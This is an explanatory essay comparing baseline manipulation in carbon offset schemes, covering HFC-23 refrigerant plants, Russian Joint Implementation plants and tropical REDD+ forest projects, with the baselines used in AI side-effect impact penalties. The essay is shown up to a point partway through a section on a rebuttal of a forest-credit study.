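# Baseline manipulation in carbon offsets and what it implies for AI impact measures

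## What a baseline does in an offset scheme and in an AI side-effect penalty

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Projects include wind farms, cleaner cookstoves, chemical plants that destroy a waste gas, and forests left uncleared. A buyer who uses a credit to make up for its own emissions is offsetting them, and the credit is then usually called a carbon offset. Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik (2026), in *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets*, trace the practice to American air pollution policy. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act let power plants exceed local limits if they paid other facilities to cut more of the same pollutant. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 extended the idea internationally, and by 2024 credits totaled nearly 6 billion tonnes.

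The swap makes sense only if the project saved the tonne. That depends on what would have happened without the project (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Offset schemes therefore estimate the counterfactual and issue credits for the gap between that estimate, called the baseline, and what the project actually emits.

Some AI safety researchers want an AI agent to carry out its task without doing needless damage. They measure the damage by comparing the world with a baseline state.

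### How a credit is calculated

Write B for the emissions in the baseline, E for the emissions observed once the project is running, and E* for the emissions that would truly have occurred without it. Then:

- credits issued = B − E
- real reduction = E* − E
- over-crediting = B − E*

The third line is just the first minus the second. Of the three quantities, only E is open to measurement.

A hypothetical forest project counts its credits in hectares (a real one would convert them into tonnes of carbon). The baseline loss is 200 hectares and the forest loses 50, so the developer collects credits for 150. If the forest would have lost 80 hectares without the project, then the project saved 30 and the other 120 are over-crediting. The over-crediting ratio, credits claimed divided by real reductions, is 150/30, or 5.

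That ratio is very sensitive to the true figure when the real reduction is small. If the true figure had been 60 instead of 80, the over-credited area would have grown only from 120 hectares to 140, but the ratio would have tripled to 15. At 50, the project would have saved nothing and the ratio would be undefined.

A baseline can also understate the loss that would have happened. If the forest would really have lost 260 hectares, the project saved 210 but got credit for only 150, so 60 hectares of savings went uncredited. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, a paper on plants that destroy a very potent greenhouse gas, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) argue that a fair account of a scheme has to set this under-crediting against the over-crediting. Their arithmetic is right, at least for measuring a whole program's effect on total emissions, but under-crediting elsewhere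 doesn't help a buyer who holds credits from an over-credited project.

Actual programs make further deductions before they issue credits. The largest program in the voluntary market is the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), run by the American non-profit Verra. The *VCS Standard* requires forest projects to deduct leakage (clearing that moves to nearby land instead of stopping) and to put some credits into a shared buffer in case the trees later burn or fall. Neither deduction corrects a bad baseline. If they removed a fifth of the 150 hectares in the example, the project would still get credit for 120 hectares when it had saved only 30.

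Another common term is additionality. Verra defines an activity as additional if its reductions go beyond "business as usual" and it would not have happened without the incentive from carbon markets. Part of the test is legal and fairly easy to check. In a high-income country, for instance, the law must not already require the activity. The rest depends on what the owner would have done without the money. If a project is not additional, E* equals E and every credit is over-crediting, however careful the calculation. An additional project can also be over-credited. The forest project above is additional because it saved 30 hectares that would otherwise have been lost, but its developer still received five times too many credits. For this reason, Munnings and colleagues separate the question of whether the credits caused the activity from the question of how much it achieved.

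### Who sets the baseline, and who checks it

The developer sets the baseline within Verra's rules. Verra approves a methodology for each type of project, and the developer picks one that applies, follows it to determine the baseline, and justifies the choice. Verra also tells developers to choose assumptions that help ensure they do not overestimate reductions.

Next, an auditor (a "validation and verification body") validates the project's design and later verifies the reductions. The developer then sends the paperwork to Verra. According to Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), the staff check that the documents are complete, may also check their accuracy, and issue the credits if the project conforms to the rules.

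In most crediting programs, the developer hires and pays the auditor, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), a governance body that sets a quality threshold for credits. Participants in that work also said that outsiders tend to mistake an audit for a verdict on a project's overall quality, when the auditor mainly assesses whether the project conforms to specified criteria. This distinction matters for baselines because a baseline can follow an approved methodology exactly and still be far above E*.

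Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese argue in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, that it matters a lot who pays the auditors. Auditors compete for developers' business, and an auditor who strikes out a large share of the credits can't expect a second contract. Bias can also arise without payment. In experiments, auditors who were merely told that they were acting for one side of an invented transaction leaned towards that side in their judgments.

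Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply to the paper behind that interview, points out that the party seeking certification also pays in financial auditing and food inspection ("Who else would?"). On this view, who pays matters less than the safeguards, which are accreditation, internal review of every audit, and sanctions, such as the suspension of four auditors involved in 37 rice-growing projects. Since then Verra has published performance results for auditors, partly to help developers choose one. That helps if developers want a strict auditor, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

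The two sides also disagree about how widespread the problem is among auditors. Giles and Coglianese found that roughly two-thirds of Verra's current auditors had worked on at least one of 95 projects with serious over-claiming. Verra counts four auditors as responsible for most of the validations with identified problems. Both can be true, but neither figure measures how often auditors miss an inflated baseline, because the 95 projects were selected for having gone wrong. The argument about incentives seems sound on the direction of the bias, but these figures don't establish its size.

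### Four ways for a baseline to end up too high

The most blatant form of baseline manipulation is to raise emissions on purpose. If a plant's past emissions determine its baseline, the operator can inflate it by emitting more during the reference period, the stretch of time from which the program takes its data. Munnings and colleagues call this by the economists' term, moral hazard. The extra emissions do harm, and the inflated baseline later earns the operator credits that don't represent real reductions.

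Adverse selection can bias a baseline even when nobody tampers with it. Suppose a rule gives every forest of a certain kind a baseline loss of 100 hectares, but half of these forests would really lose 40 and half would lose 160. The rule is right on average. But an owner who expects to lose 40 can enroll, change nothing and collect credits for 60 hectares, while an owner who expects to lose 160 has to save 60 hectares before earning any credits. If owners know their land better than the program does, the first group will enroll and the second mostly won't. The baseline will then greatly overstate the expected losses of the forests that enroll.

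A developer can also raise B without changing what happened in the past, by choosing favourable reference areas, time windows and models from those the rules permit. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, regard this flexibility as one of the main weaknesses of forest baselines. A forest project earns more credits the more "catastrophic" its baseline, so each of these choices affects the developer's revenue.

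Finally, baselines can be wrong because of honest forecast error. Deforestation rises and falls with politics, commodity prices and migration, and a baseline fixed in advance from a historical average will miss these changes even if the forecaster has no stake in the result. On its own, this kind of error should make baselines too low about as often as too high. In practice, it usually leads to adverse selection, because any forecast that happens to be too high gives projects a reason to enroll.

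An inflated baseline does not by itself prove intent. The same 120-hectare gap B − E* could arise because somebody cleared extra land in the reference period, because the owner knew the forest was safe, because a consultant chose whichever of five permitted models predicted the most clearing, or because beef prices fell. Coglianese makes a similar point about auditors in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, saying that systematic bias can arise among people acting in good faith. Separating these causes requires other evidence, such as a jump in emissions just when the reference period opened, a comparison of the owners who enrolled with those who stayed out, or a recalculation under the permitted methods the developer did not choose.

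### The vase and the omelette

The AI problem concerns agents, which are programs that choose actions to maximize a numerical score. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with two examples. In one, the agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Left to itself, the agent will break something irreversibly in both cases. The broken vase is a side effect, because the agent could have walked around it and arrived slightly later, while the broken eggs are an intended effect, because making an omelette requires breaking them.

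A designer could write a rule against breaking vases, but would then need another rule for everything else that might get broken. Banning all irreversible change would be too broad, since it would forbid making an omelette even when someone wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalize disturbance in general.

In their formula, a state, s, is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including where the agent is and whether the vase is whole. An action is what the agent does in one time step. The reward, r, is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. The null action is doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This is fairly simple in a toy grid world, but Victoria Krakovna conceded on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" is much less well defined in the real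 world.

With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

r − β·d(s; s′)

where s is the state that its action has led to and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. There are many candidates for d; the one that Krakovna and colleagues propose looks at every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. The factor β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

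Some made-up numbers show how β is meant to stop the agent from breaking a vase while still letting it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose reaching point B is worth 10 by the direct route, which breaks the vase, and 9 by the detour. The omelette is worth 50, and any breakage counts as a deviation of 1. With β at 5, the direct route yields 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent takes the detour for 9. The omelette yields 50 − 5 = 45, compared with 0 for leaving the eggs alone, so the agent cooks. Any β between 1 and 50 gives the same result, but below 1 the agent breaks the vase, and above 50 it doesn't make the omelette.

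Here d treats the vase and the eggs alike. Only the rewards distinguish the two cases, and this works because the agent gains so little by breaking the vase. It is doubtful that a measure can leave out human preferences like this and still be useful. On AXRP, Krakovna gave an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the spill is a real loss if it was special, and the measure could reflect that difference only if it included information about what people value. Krakovna thought a useful measure would probably need some of this information.

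Krakovna and colleagues compare three options for s′. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The inaction baseline, which they trace to Armstrong and Levinstein, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which they adapt from Turner and colleagues, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

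Like the offset calculation, the side-effect penalty compares an actual outcome with a reference outcome and bases a payoff on the gap. But a larger gap raises a developer's payoff and lowers an agent's score. At a price of p per credit, a developer earns p·(B − E), so it profits from a baseline far above actual emissions, and raising the baseline B by one tonne earns exactly as much as cutting actual emissions E by one tonne. The agent benefits instead from a baseline close to what actually happens.

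## Refrigerant plants paid to destroy HFC-23

Chemical plants make the refrigerant HCFC-22 by replacing two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms with fluorine. Some molecules lose all three and become HFC-23, a waste gas. Munnings and colleagues give waste ratios (HFC-23 as a percentage of HCFC-22 by weight) from 1.37% at one large, very well-run plant to more than 4%. Operators can lower the ratio by adjusting the process, which also produces more refrigerant from the same ingredients, but they need an incinerator to destroy the remaining HFC-23. As far as Munnings and colleagues know, no plant in a developing country installed one until carbon credits paid for it.

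Those credits came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the part of the Kyoto Protocol under which projects in developing countries could sell credits to richer ones. Kyoto's accounting rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. An incinerator cost about $13.6 million, which a plant could recover by destroying 116 tonnes of HFC-23 at $10 a credit, a mid-range price for 2008 to 2012. By July 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had earned 540 million credits, about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued.

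The incinerators were very likely additional. The dispute is about how much HFC-23 there would have been to burn.

### The ceiling on credits

The CDM's methodology for these projects, AM0001, limited how much HFC-23 each plant could earn credits for destroying each year. Regulators took the plant's highest annual HCFC-22 output in three reference years between 2000 and 2004 and multiplied it by a cut-off ratio, which was the plant's lowest annual waste ratio in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. Plants without three years of records didn't qualify, so nobody could earn credits by building a new one.

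Each year the plant earned credits for the HFC-23 it generated and destroyed, up to the ceiling. Suppose the output cap is 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and the cut-off is 3%. A plant producing at both limits destroys 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 300 × 11,700, or about 3.5 million, credits. If the operator improves the process and the ratio falls to 1.1%, the plant destroys only 110 tonnes and earns about 1.3 million credits.

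The improvement therefore loses the operator 2.2 million credits a year, worth $22 million at $10 each. In 2008 the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne, which would make the 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant worth roughly $12 million. China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65%, but even after the tax the operator would have lost almost $8 million a year by running a cleaner plant.

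Operators could exploit this rule by raising output or waste during the reference years to get a higher ceiling, and by later continuing to generate waste up to that ceiling. Either way, the credited baseline B exceeds E*, the emissions that would have occurred without the credits.

Operators who raised a plant's ceiling once could benefit in every year of crediting. An extra 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in the plant's best reference year added 351,000 credits (1,000 × 3% × 11,700) to each year's ceiling. Over a seven-year crediting period, that was nearly 2.5 million credits, and operators could renew twice, for 21 years in all. To collect the credits, they had to keep making the extra 1,000 tonnes each year, but they could sell it. Inflating the ratio was harder because the lowest year counted, so one year with a low ratio would undo the effort.

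### Weak evidence from the reference years

The HFC-23 program became public in 2003 and the reference data ran through 2004, so operators had at least a year to react. Michael Wara, an environmental law researcher at Stanford, found that HCFC-22 output at seven plants grew by 25% a year from 2002 to 2004, compared with a forecast of 16.5% for developing countries as a whole. Munnings and colleagues cite this finding as a sign that plants may have raised output on purpose.

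It isn't a strong sign. The forecast assumed that developing countries together would add about 26,000 tonnes of output a year, and China alone went on to add nearly 50,000 a year between 2002 and 2010. So the forecast was too low in general, and the seven plants may simply have been part of a boom. (Credits may have fed the boom too, so this doesn't clear them.)

The waste ratios look even less like manipulation. Munnings and colleagues list them for 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico. Three plants raised their ratio between 2003 and 2004, but none gained a higher cut-off, because two already had a cleaner year on record and the third was above 3% throughout. At another three, the ratio fell below 3% for the first time in 2004, which lowered their cut-offs for years to come. An operator trying to inflate the baseline is unlikely to have done that. Total HFC-23 from the 12 plants rose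 by 5.5% that year, less than half the forecast rate. Ratios might have fallen even faster without the CDM, but testing that would require data from earlier years.

### Plants that ran at the cut-off

Much better evidence comes from the years after regulators had fixed the ceilings. In 2010 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch formally asked the CDM to change the methodology. Its submission, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, covers the 19 HFC-23 projects then registered, 17 of which had already received credits, and draws on about 160 of their monitoring reports.

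Eleven of the 17 plants ran at or just above their cut-off ratio in one report after another, although most had varied far more before 2005. Chance and chemistry are poor explanations for this. At five of the eleven, the ratio had never been below 3% in 2002–04, so their cut-off was the default that regulators had written into the rule. Operators had a financial reason to stay at that number. Extra waste above 3% earned no credits and used up ingredients, while letting the ratio fall below 3% forfeited 11,700 credits for every tonne of waste avoided. One of the Chinese plants, project 193, had a ratio of 5.8% in 2002 and 4.1% in 2004. During crediting, its ratio fell to just over 3% and stayed there.

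Another plant, project 449, ran below its cut-off in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one, possibly because the operator took time to work out the rule. Three more, including one in South Korea, moved above and below the cut-off. Carbon Market Watch suggests that their operators either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to exploit it.

Output at some plants also seems to have followed the credits. Project 767 in China made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its output cap for the year. It then cut back, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of the new crediting year. A plant can keep making and selling refrigerant after it reaches its cap, so the stoppage suggests that the refrigerant wasn't worth making without the credits.

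Munnings and colleagues are more cautious about this case. They found no such dips at project 838, which had the same crediting calendar as project 767. But output at 767 also fluctuated at other times of year, so the stoppage could have been maintenance. The restart date doesn't rule this out, since an operator who has to close for repairs would sensibly choose the weeks without credits.

If plants did overproduce, they probably sold the surplus refrigerant instead of venting it, according to Carbon Market Watch's follow-up note *REV0186*. The surplus would then have displaced refrigerant made elsewhere. Most plants in industrialized countries already destroyed much of their HFC-23, so a credited plant that took sales from one of them earned credits for destroying HFC-23 even though the other plant would have emitted little of it.

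### Two periods without credits

The remaining two of the 17 plants were Quimobásicos in Mexico and Changshu in China. Each went through one whole monitoring period in which it could earn no credits because it had already reached its output cap for the year. During that period, the waste ratio fell well below the cut-off at both plants, reaching 1.1% at Changshu. Both had run above the cut-off in the periods when they could earn credits.

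These periods amount to a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can use almost as if they had. Only the payment changes at each plant, so its effect isn't confused with differences in age and design, as it would be in a comparison between credited and uncredited plants. If the waste ratio falls when the payment stops, the payment had probably been keeping it high. This is the closest anyone has come to observing E* for these plants.

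But these are only two of about 160 periods, and other things may have changed besides the payment. Munnings and colleagues report that the Mexican plant's monthly output fell below a quarter of its average after it reached the cap. The waste ratio depends on operating conditions, so a plant running at such a low load may produce waste at a different rate for purely technical reasons.

The 1.1% figure also may not apply to other plants. Changshu was unusually clean to begin with, and its cut-off was 1.64%. If it would have run at 1.1% without credits, its over-crediting ratio was 1.64/1.1, or about 1.5, and a third of its credits were excess. The gap between 3% and 1.1% in the 10,000-tonne example would apply only to an average plant that could match Changshu, and some plants may not be able to. Plants that switch between HCFC-22 and other products had ratios of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 about half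 a percentage point higher than those that didn't.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a 2011 journal article by the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider, also found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and that the crediting rules mainly determined how much HCFC-22 they made. The article also draws on data from the registered projects, so it isn't independent confirmation. The two quiet periods would be weak evidence by themselves. Together with eleven plants at their cut-offs, they are good evidence that many operators kept their waste ratios high on purpose, though they don't show precisely by how much.

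### Russian plants after the ceilings went

A clearer case comes from Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's counterpart to the CDM for projects in industrialized countries. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants on two sites. Two made HCFC-22 and produced HFC-23 as waste. The other two made sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas treated as 23,900 times as potent as carbon dioxide under Kyoto's accounting rules, and lost some of it as waste.

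*Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), a working paper from the Stockholm Environment Institute, describes two projects covering three of the plants. Both started with the CDM methodology and its safeguards. In June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and applied the new calculation back to January 2010. Credits were selling for more than €10 at the time. From the second quarter of 2011, waste rose abruptly to levels these plants had never reached before and stayed high. Most of the increase was in waste per tonne of product, so growing sales can't explain it.

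Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. That implies an over-crediting ratio of about 3 to 5. The auditor, Bureau Veritas, didn't object, and it also passed reports in which a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it had generated.

This is better evidence than the two quiet periods in Mexico and China, because the jump came at several plants and for two gases, just when more waste began to earn more credits. The evidence from the fourth plant, at Perm, is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 there was 16.9% of useful output in 2008–10, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits. But the developer drew up that project only in 2011–12 and claimed credits retroactively,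 so the waste of 2008–10 can't have been a response to its approval. The companies didn't answer a request for comment.

Host countries could supervise Joint Implementation projects themselves, and Schneider told the magazine that only 3% of the program's credits had come from projects under international oversight. The Russian episode suggests that the CDM's ceilings, though flawed, had been preventing much worse abuse.

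### Whether under-crediting made up for it

The same rule could also under-credit plants, because a plant whose waste would have grown past its ceiling got no credit for destroying the excess. The evidence above therefore doesn't give a total for the CDM. Munnings and colleagues tried to add up both over-crediting and under-crediting for the 12 plants in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. They projected what each plant would have emitted without the CDM ("business as usual") and compared the projection with its ceiling. The table gives their results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the version they think best represents how the CDM actually ran.

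| Business as usual | Over-credited | Under-credited | Net excess of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The plants received credits for 41,527 tonnes, the same figure in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the projections. Munnings and colleagues favour the middle row and conclude that over- and under-crediting nearly cancelled.

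The low and high projections both seem wrong for these plants. The low one assumes that incinerators would have spread through developing countries without the CDM, but Munnings and colleagues themselves know of no plant where that happened. The high one applies the growth rate for developing countries as a whole to each existing plant, but much of that growth came from new plants, which couldn't join the CDM.

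The middle row is based on advice from Archie McCulloch, an expert on HFC-23, that a single plant might raise its emissions by up to 25% over five years. Munnings and colleagues apply the full 25% to every plant, starting from its 2002 emissions, and then hold emissions flat. The near-perfect balance is therefore partly luck, and it depends heavily on Project 193, the plant that came down to 3% and stayed there. That plant accounts for 3,483 of the 5,941 under-credited tonnes. Its projection starts from 2002, when its waste ratio was 5.8%, and leaves out the fall to 4.1% by 2004, before any crediting began.

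The plant expected to earn 5.8 million credits a year, which puts its ceiling at about 500 tonnes of HFC-23. A rough correction that scales its projected emissions down to the 2004 ratio, and changes nothing else, removes about 2,200 tonnes of under-crediting. The 12 plants together would then have received about 5% too many credits. If the other plants would also have become cleaner without the CDM, as the quiet periods suggest, the excess would be larger.

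It is hard to say how much cleaner, but plants that had no credits to gain offer one test. The atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and co-workers used measurements of HFC-23 in the air to infer a waste ratio of 3.7% for uncredited plants in developing countries in 2006–08. A 3% cut-off is below that figure, so it seems to favour the climate over the plants. Carbon Market Watch, which was asking for a lower ratio, objects that another estimate of global emissions would reduce the result to 2.86%, and that errors in reported HCFC-22 output could distort it further. These objections are fair, but even 2.86% is far above 1.1%.

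More recent figures give a rate between 1.1% and 3.7%. Countries reported generating 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, before any destruction, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Reported HCFC-22 production that year was about 1.18 million tonnes, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* by Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025). The ratio was therefore about 2.1%, long after the CDM's credits had ended. Many of today's plants are newer, so this isn't a direct estimate of what the credited plants would have done, but it makes both 1.1% and 3.7% look extreme as averages.

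The credits understated HFC-23's warming effect, a source of under-crediting that doesn't depend on any projection. Scientists have since revised that effect from 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide to about 14,800 times. Each tonne of HFC-23 actually avoided therefore prevented about a quarter more warming than its credits counted, which could offset a moderate amount of over-crediting. So the finding that the CDM's HFC-23 credits roughly balanced in total may be close to correct, even though the calculation behind it is fragile. That finding doesn't contradict the evidence that individual operators inflated their waste.

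### A 1% ratio, a ban and the return of the gas

The CDM eventually replaced the 3% default with 1%, below any ratio that the credited plants had reported. The plant with a 10,000-tonne output cap would then get about 1.2 million credits a year whether it ran at 1.1% or 3%, so its operator would no longer lose credits by running it more cleanly. The rule also under-credits on purpose. A plant at 3% destroys three tonnes of HFC-23 for every tonne credited.

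Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%. It argued that at 1%, credits could still be worth more than the cost of making HCFC-22, so operators would have a reason to overproduce it and to resist closing old plants as the Montreal Protocol phased it out. It calculated that at 0.2%, credits sold for $1 each would still cover an incinerator's running costs.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, the economist Raphael Calel (2011) argued that no baseline would fix this. Calel models the problem as a game with two moves. First, a developer decides whether to run a plant that is profitable only if it earns credits. If the plant runs, the CDM's board then decides whether to issue them. Refusing would punish the developer, but the plant would vent its waste. The board cares about emissions, so it issues the credits. The developer foresees this and runs the plant.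 Even if the board knows the true baseline perfectly, it can still pay for emissions that its own payments brought about.

The argument works only for plants that would otherwise have closed or never opened, and the ban on new plants left few of those. Calel also doubted that the CDM could commit to issuing fewer credits, but it did so with the 1% ratio. He was right, though, that refusing to pay has a downside. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had already done the same. These bans removed the plants' main reason to keep the incinerators running.

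In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) estimated global HFC-23 emissions using air measurements from five remote stations and a model of the atmosphere. Emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, as CDM incinerators came into use and industrialized countries made their own cuts. By 2014, when the last reported CDM destruction ended, they had risen to 14,500 tonnes. New plants outside the CDM account for part of the rise. Emissions would have been higher still if all the incinerators had shut down, so Stanley and colleagues think some kept running without credits.

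The fall and rise are good evidence that the credits paid for real destruction, but they can't show whether the baselines were right, because if an operator generates extra HFC-23 to earn credits and then burns it, none of it reaches the air.

Governments then turned from credits to direct requirements. China reported that it had cut HFC-23 emissions from HCFC-22 production by 98% in 2017, and India ordered its producers to destroy the gas from October 2016. If both had succeeded, global emissions in 2017 would have been about 2,400 tonnes. Instead, they reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that ratify it to destroy by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) reports that emissions peaked at 17,300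 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 tonnes in 2023.

HFC-23 emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Countries declared 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions for that year, and the panel estimates that all other known industrial sources bring the total to at most 3,500. That leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained, equivalent to nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Montzka and colleagues note that reported and measured emissions had agreed well for some 20 years, including the whole CDM period, before they diverged in 2015.

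Adam and colleagues estimate that eastern China accounts for about a third of the discrepancy. Much of the rest can't be traced, because the monitoring network has no stations placed to measure emissions from India, Russia or the rest of China. An official told Inside Climate News that the amounts countries say they have destroyed are "taken at the face value" (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*).

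## Tropical forest projects that chose their own comparison areas

Forest developers don't have the kind of records of past waste that refrigerant plant operators had. Verra's rules allow projects only on land that has been forest for at least ten years, so the site shows almost no past clearing from which to project a future rate. Developers have to take the clearing rate from another area, and in the first generation of projects they chose that area themselves.

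These projects belong to REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation), a framework that grew out of United Nations climate talks in 2005. Governments run some REDD+ programs, but the credits discussed here come from separate projects. Their developers sell the credits to voluntary buyers to pay for forest monitoring and work with local communities.

### From a reference area to a baseline

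Most first-generation projects used one of four Verra methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015), which West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) describe in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. The developer picks a reference area that is supposed to face the same pressures as the project and measures how fast people cleared forest there, typically over the previous ten years. The developer then projects that rate forward, as a flat average or a trend, and works out how much of the predicted clearing would have fallen inside the project. This forecast, called an ex ante baseline because it is made before the period it covers, usually stands for ten years.

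The developer has some discretion at every step. VM0006 and VM0015 generally require features of the reference area, such as slope and elevation, to be within 10% of the project's values. VM0007 allows 20%, and VM0009 sets no numerical limit. Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which used VM0009, took its deforestation rate from an area about 650 km away that apparently had more people and was closer to big markets. VM0009 also fits an S-shaped curve to past clearing. The early part of the curve bends upwards, so predicted clearing can accelerate just as the project starts to earn credits.

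The last step, deciding how much of the predicted loss falls inside the project, can matter most. Suppose a reference area of 1 million hectares loses 1% a year, or 10,000 hectares, and contains a project of 100,000 hectares. VM0006 and VM0009 give the project a proportional share, which is 1,000 hectares a year (before some discounts). VM0007 and VM0015, the two most popular methodologies, use a risk map instead. Software scores how likely each pixel is to lose its forest, based on factors such as slope and distance from roads, and the developer assigns the 10,000 hectares to the riskiest pixels first. One map of the region might put 3,000 of those hectares inside the project, while another might put 100 there.

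Developers have to make several maps and use the one that best reproduces past clearing. The usual score, the Figure of Merit, runs from 0% when predicted and actual clearing don't overlap to 100% when they coincide. Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required between 40% and 80%, depending on the landscape. Verra later accepted a score equal to the share of the region that had lost its forest, so a map of a region that lost 5% could pass with 5%. In an earlier review of nine projects, West found that the best map scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. Auditors had validated all nine baselines. Low scores are common in land-use modelling, so they don't imply unusual carelessness, but they do mean that nobody could predict with much confidence which pixels people were going to clear, and the number of credits depended on that prediction.

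### Two ways to estimate the counterfactual afterwards

Researchers can make an ex post estimate by observing what happens in places without a project. They mostly use one of two techniques.

Matching pairs small pieces of a project with similar pieces of forest elsewhere. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, proceed as follows:

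1. They place plots of about 7 hectares across the project and the wider landscape. They leave out a 15-km belt around the project, where leakage may have added to the clearing.
2. For each plot they record conditions before the project began, including slope, elevation, travel time to a city and earlier forest loss.
3. From these features they estimate the probability that a plot belongs to the project, and they pair each project plot with an outside plot of similar probability.
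4. They drop poor pairs and check that the two groups now look alike.
5. They compare forest loss in the two groups after the project's start.

Synthetic control treats the project as a single unit. The researcher collects areas of similar size that have no project and finds the weighted mix whose past clearing best matches the project's. Suppose a project lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares in the three years before it started. Area A lost 5, 6 and 7 hectares in those years, and area B lost 20, 24 and 28. Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B reproduces the project's record exactly. If A then loses 6 hectares and B loses 21, the mix loses 11, so a project that loses 8 hectares that year has saved 3.

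A developer who had extended the old trend would have forecast a loss of 16 hectares and claimed to have prevented 8. But 5 of those 8 hectares came from a regional slowdown in forest loss, perhaps because beef prices fell, and not from the project. The synthetic control accounts for the slowdown because A and B went through it too.

Researchers often test the weighted mix of comparison areas by fitting the weights to only the first part of the pre-project record and checking whether the mix matches the project area through the rest. Even a good fit can't show what would have happened without the project. Both techniques assume that places that looked alike beforehand would have stayed alike without the project, and an unmeasured difference between them can make that assumption false.

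### Brazil, six more countries and a rebuttal

In 2020 Thales West, an environmental scientist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and colleagues used synthetic controls to evaluate projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Deforestation in the official baselines was consistently higher than in the controls. Brazil cracked down on deforestation after 2004, and forest loss fell substantially until 2012, but developers based their baselines on the high rates from before the crackdown. A developer could easily have made that mistake without intending to cheat.

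*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) studied projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. None of these countries had a comparable national fall in clearing, so the same explanation doesn't work here. The researchers found some evidence that projects had reduced deforestation at 6 of 26 sites. For 18 projects with enough public data, the developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. When the researchers replaced the official baselines with synthetic controls, 5.5 million credits (about 6%) remained. Buyers had already used 14.6 million of these projects' credits to offset their own emissions.

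Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the paper they criticized to be retracted or heavily revised. Some of them worked for a forest-mapping company or for Conservation International, which has a credited project in Peru, and one was a member of a Verra advisory group. Their criticisms deserve an answer despite these ties to the industry.

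Mitchard and colleagues objected first to the comparison areas. For Project 934, a rainforest site, three of the four areas in the synthetic control were in savanna woodland. Logging concessions covered the whole project, but none of the four areas had any. The one rainforest area was more than 600 km away, though the developer's own reference area was no nearer. For over 80% of the projects, the synthetic control had less clearing in the surrounding 10 km than the project did, which would make the projects look worse than they were. When Mitchard and colleagues applied stricter tests of fit, 24 of 30 project areas failed. Removing one filter from the procedure reversed the result for seven projects. One in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

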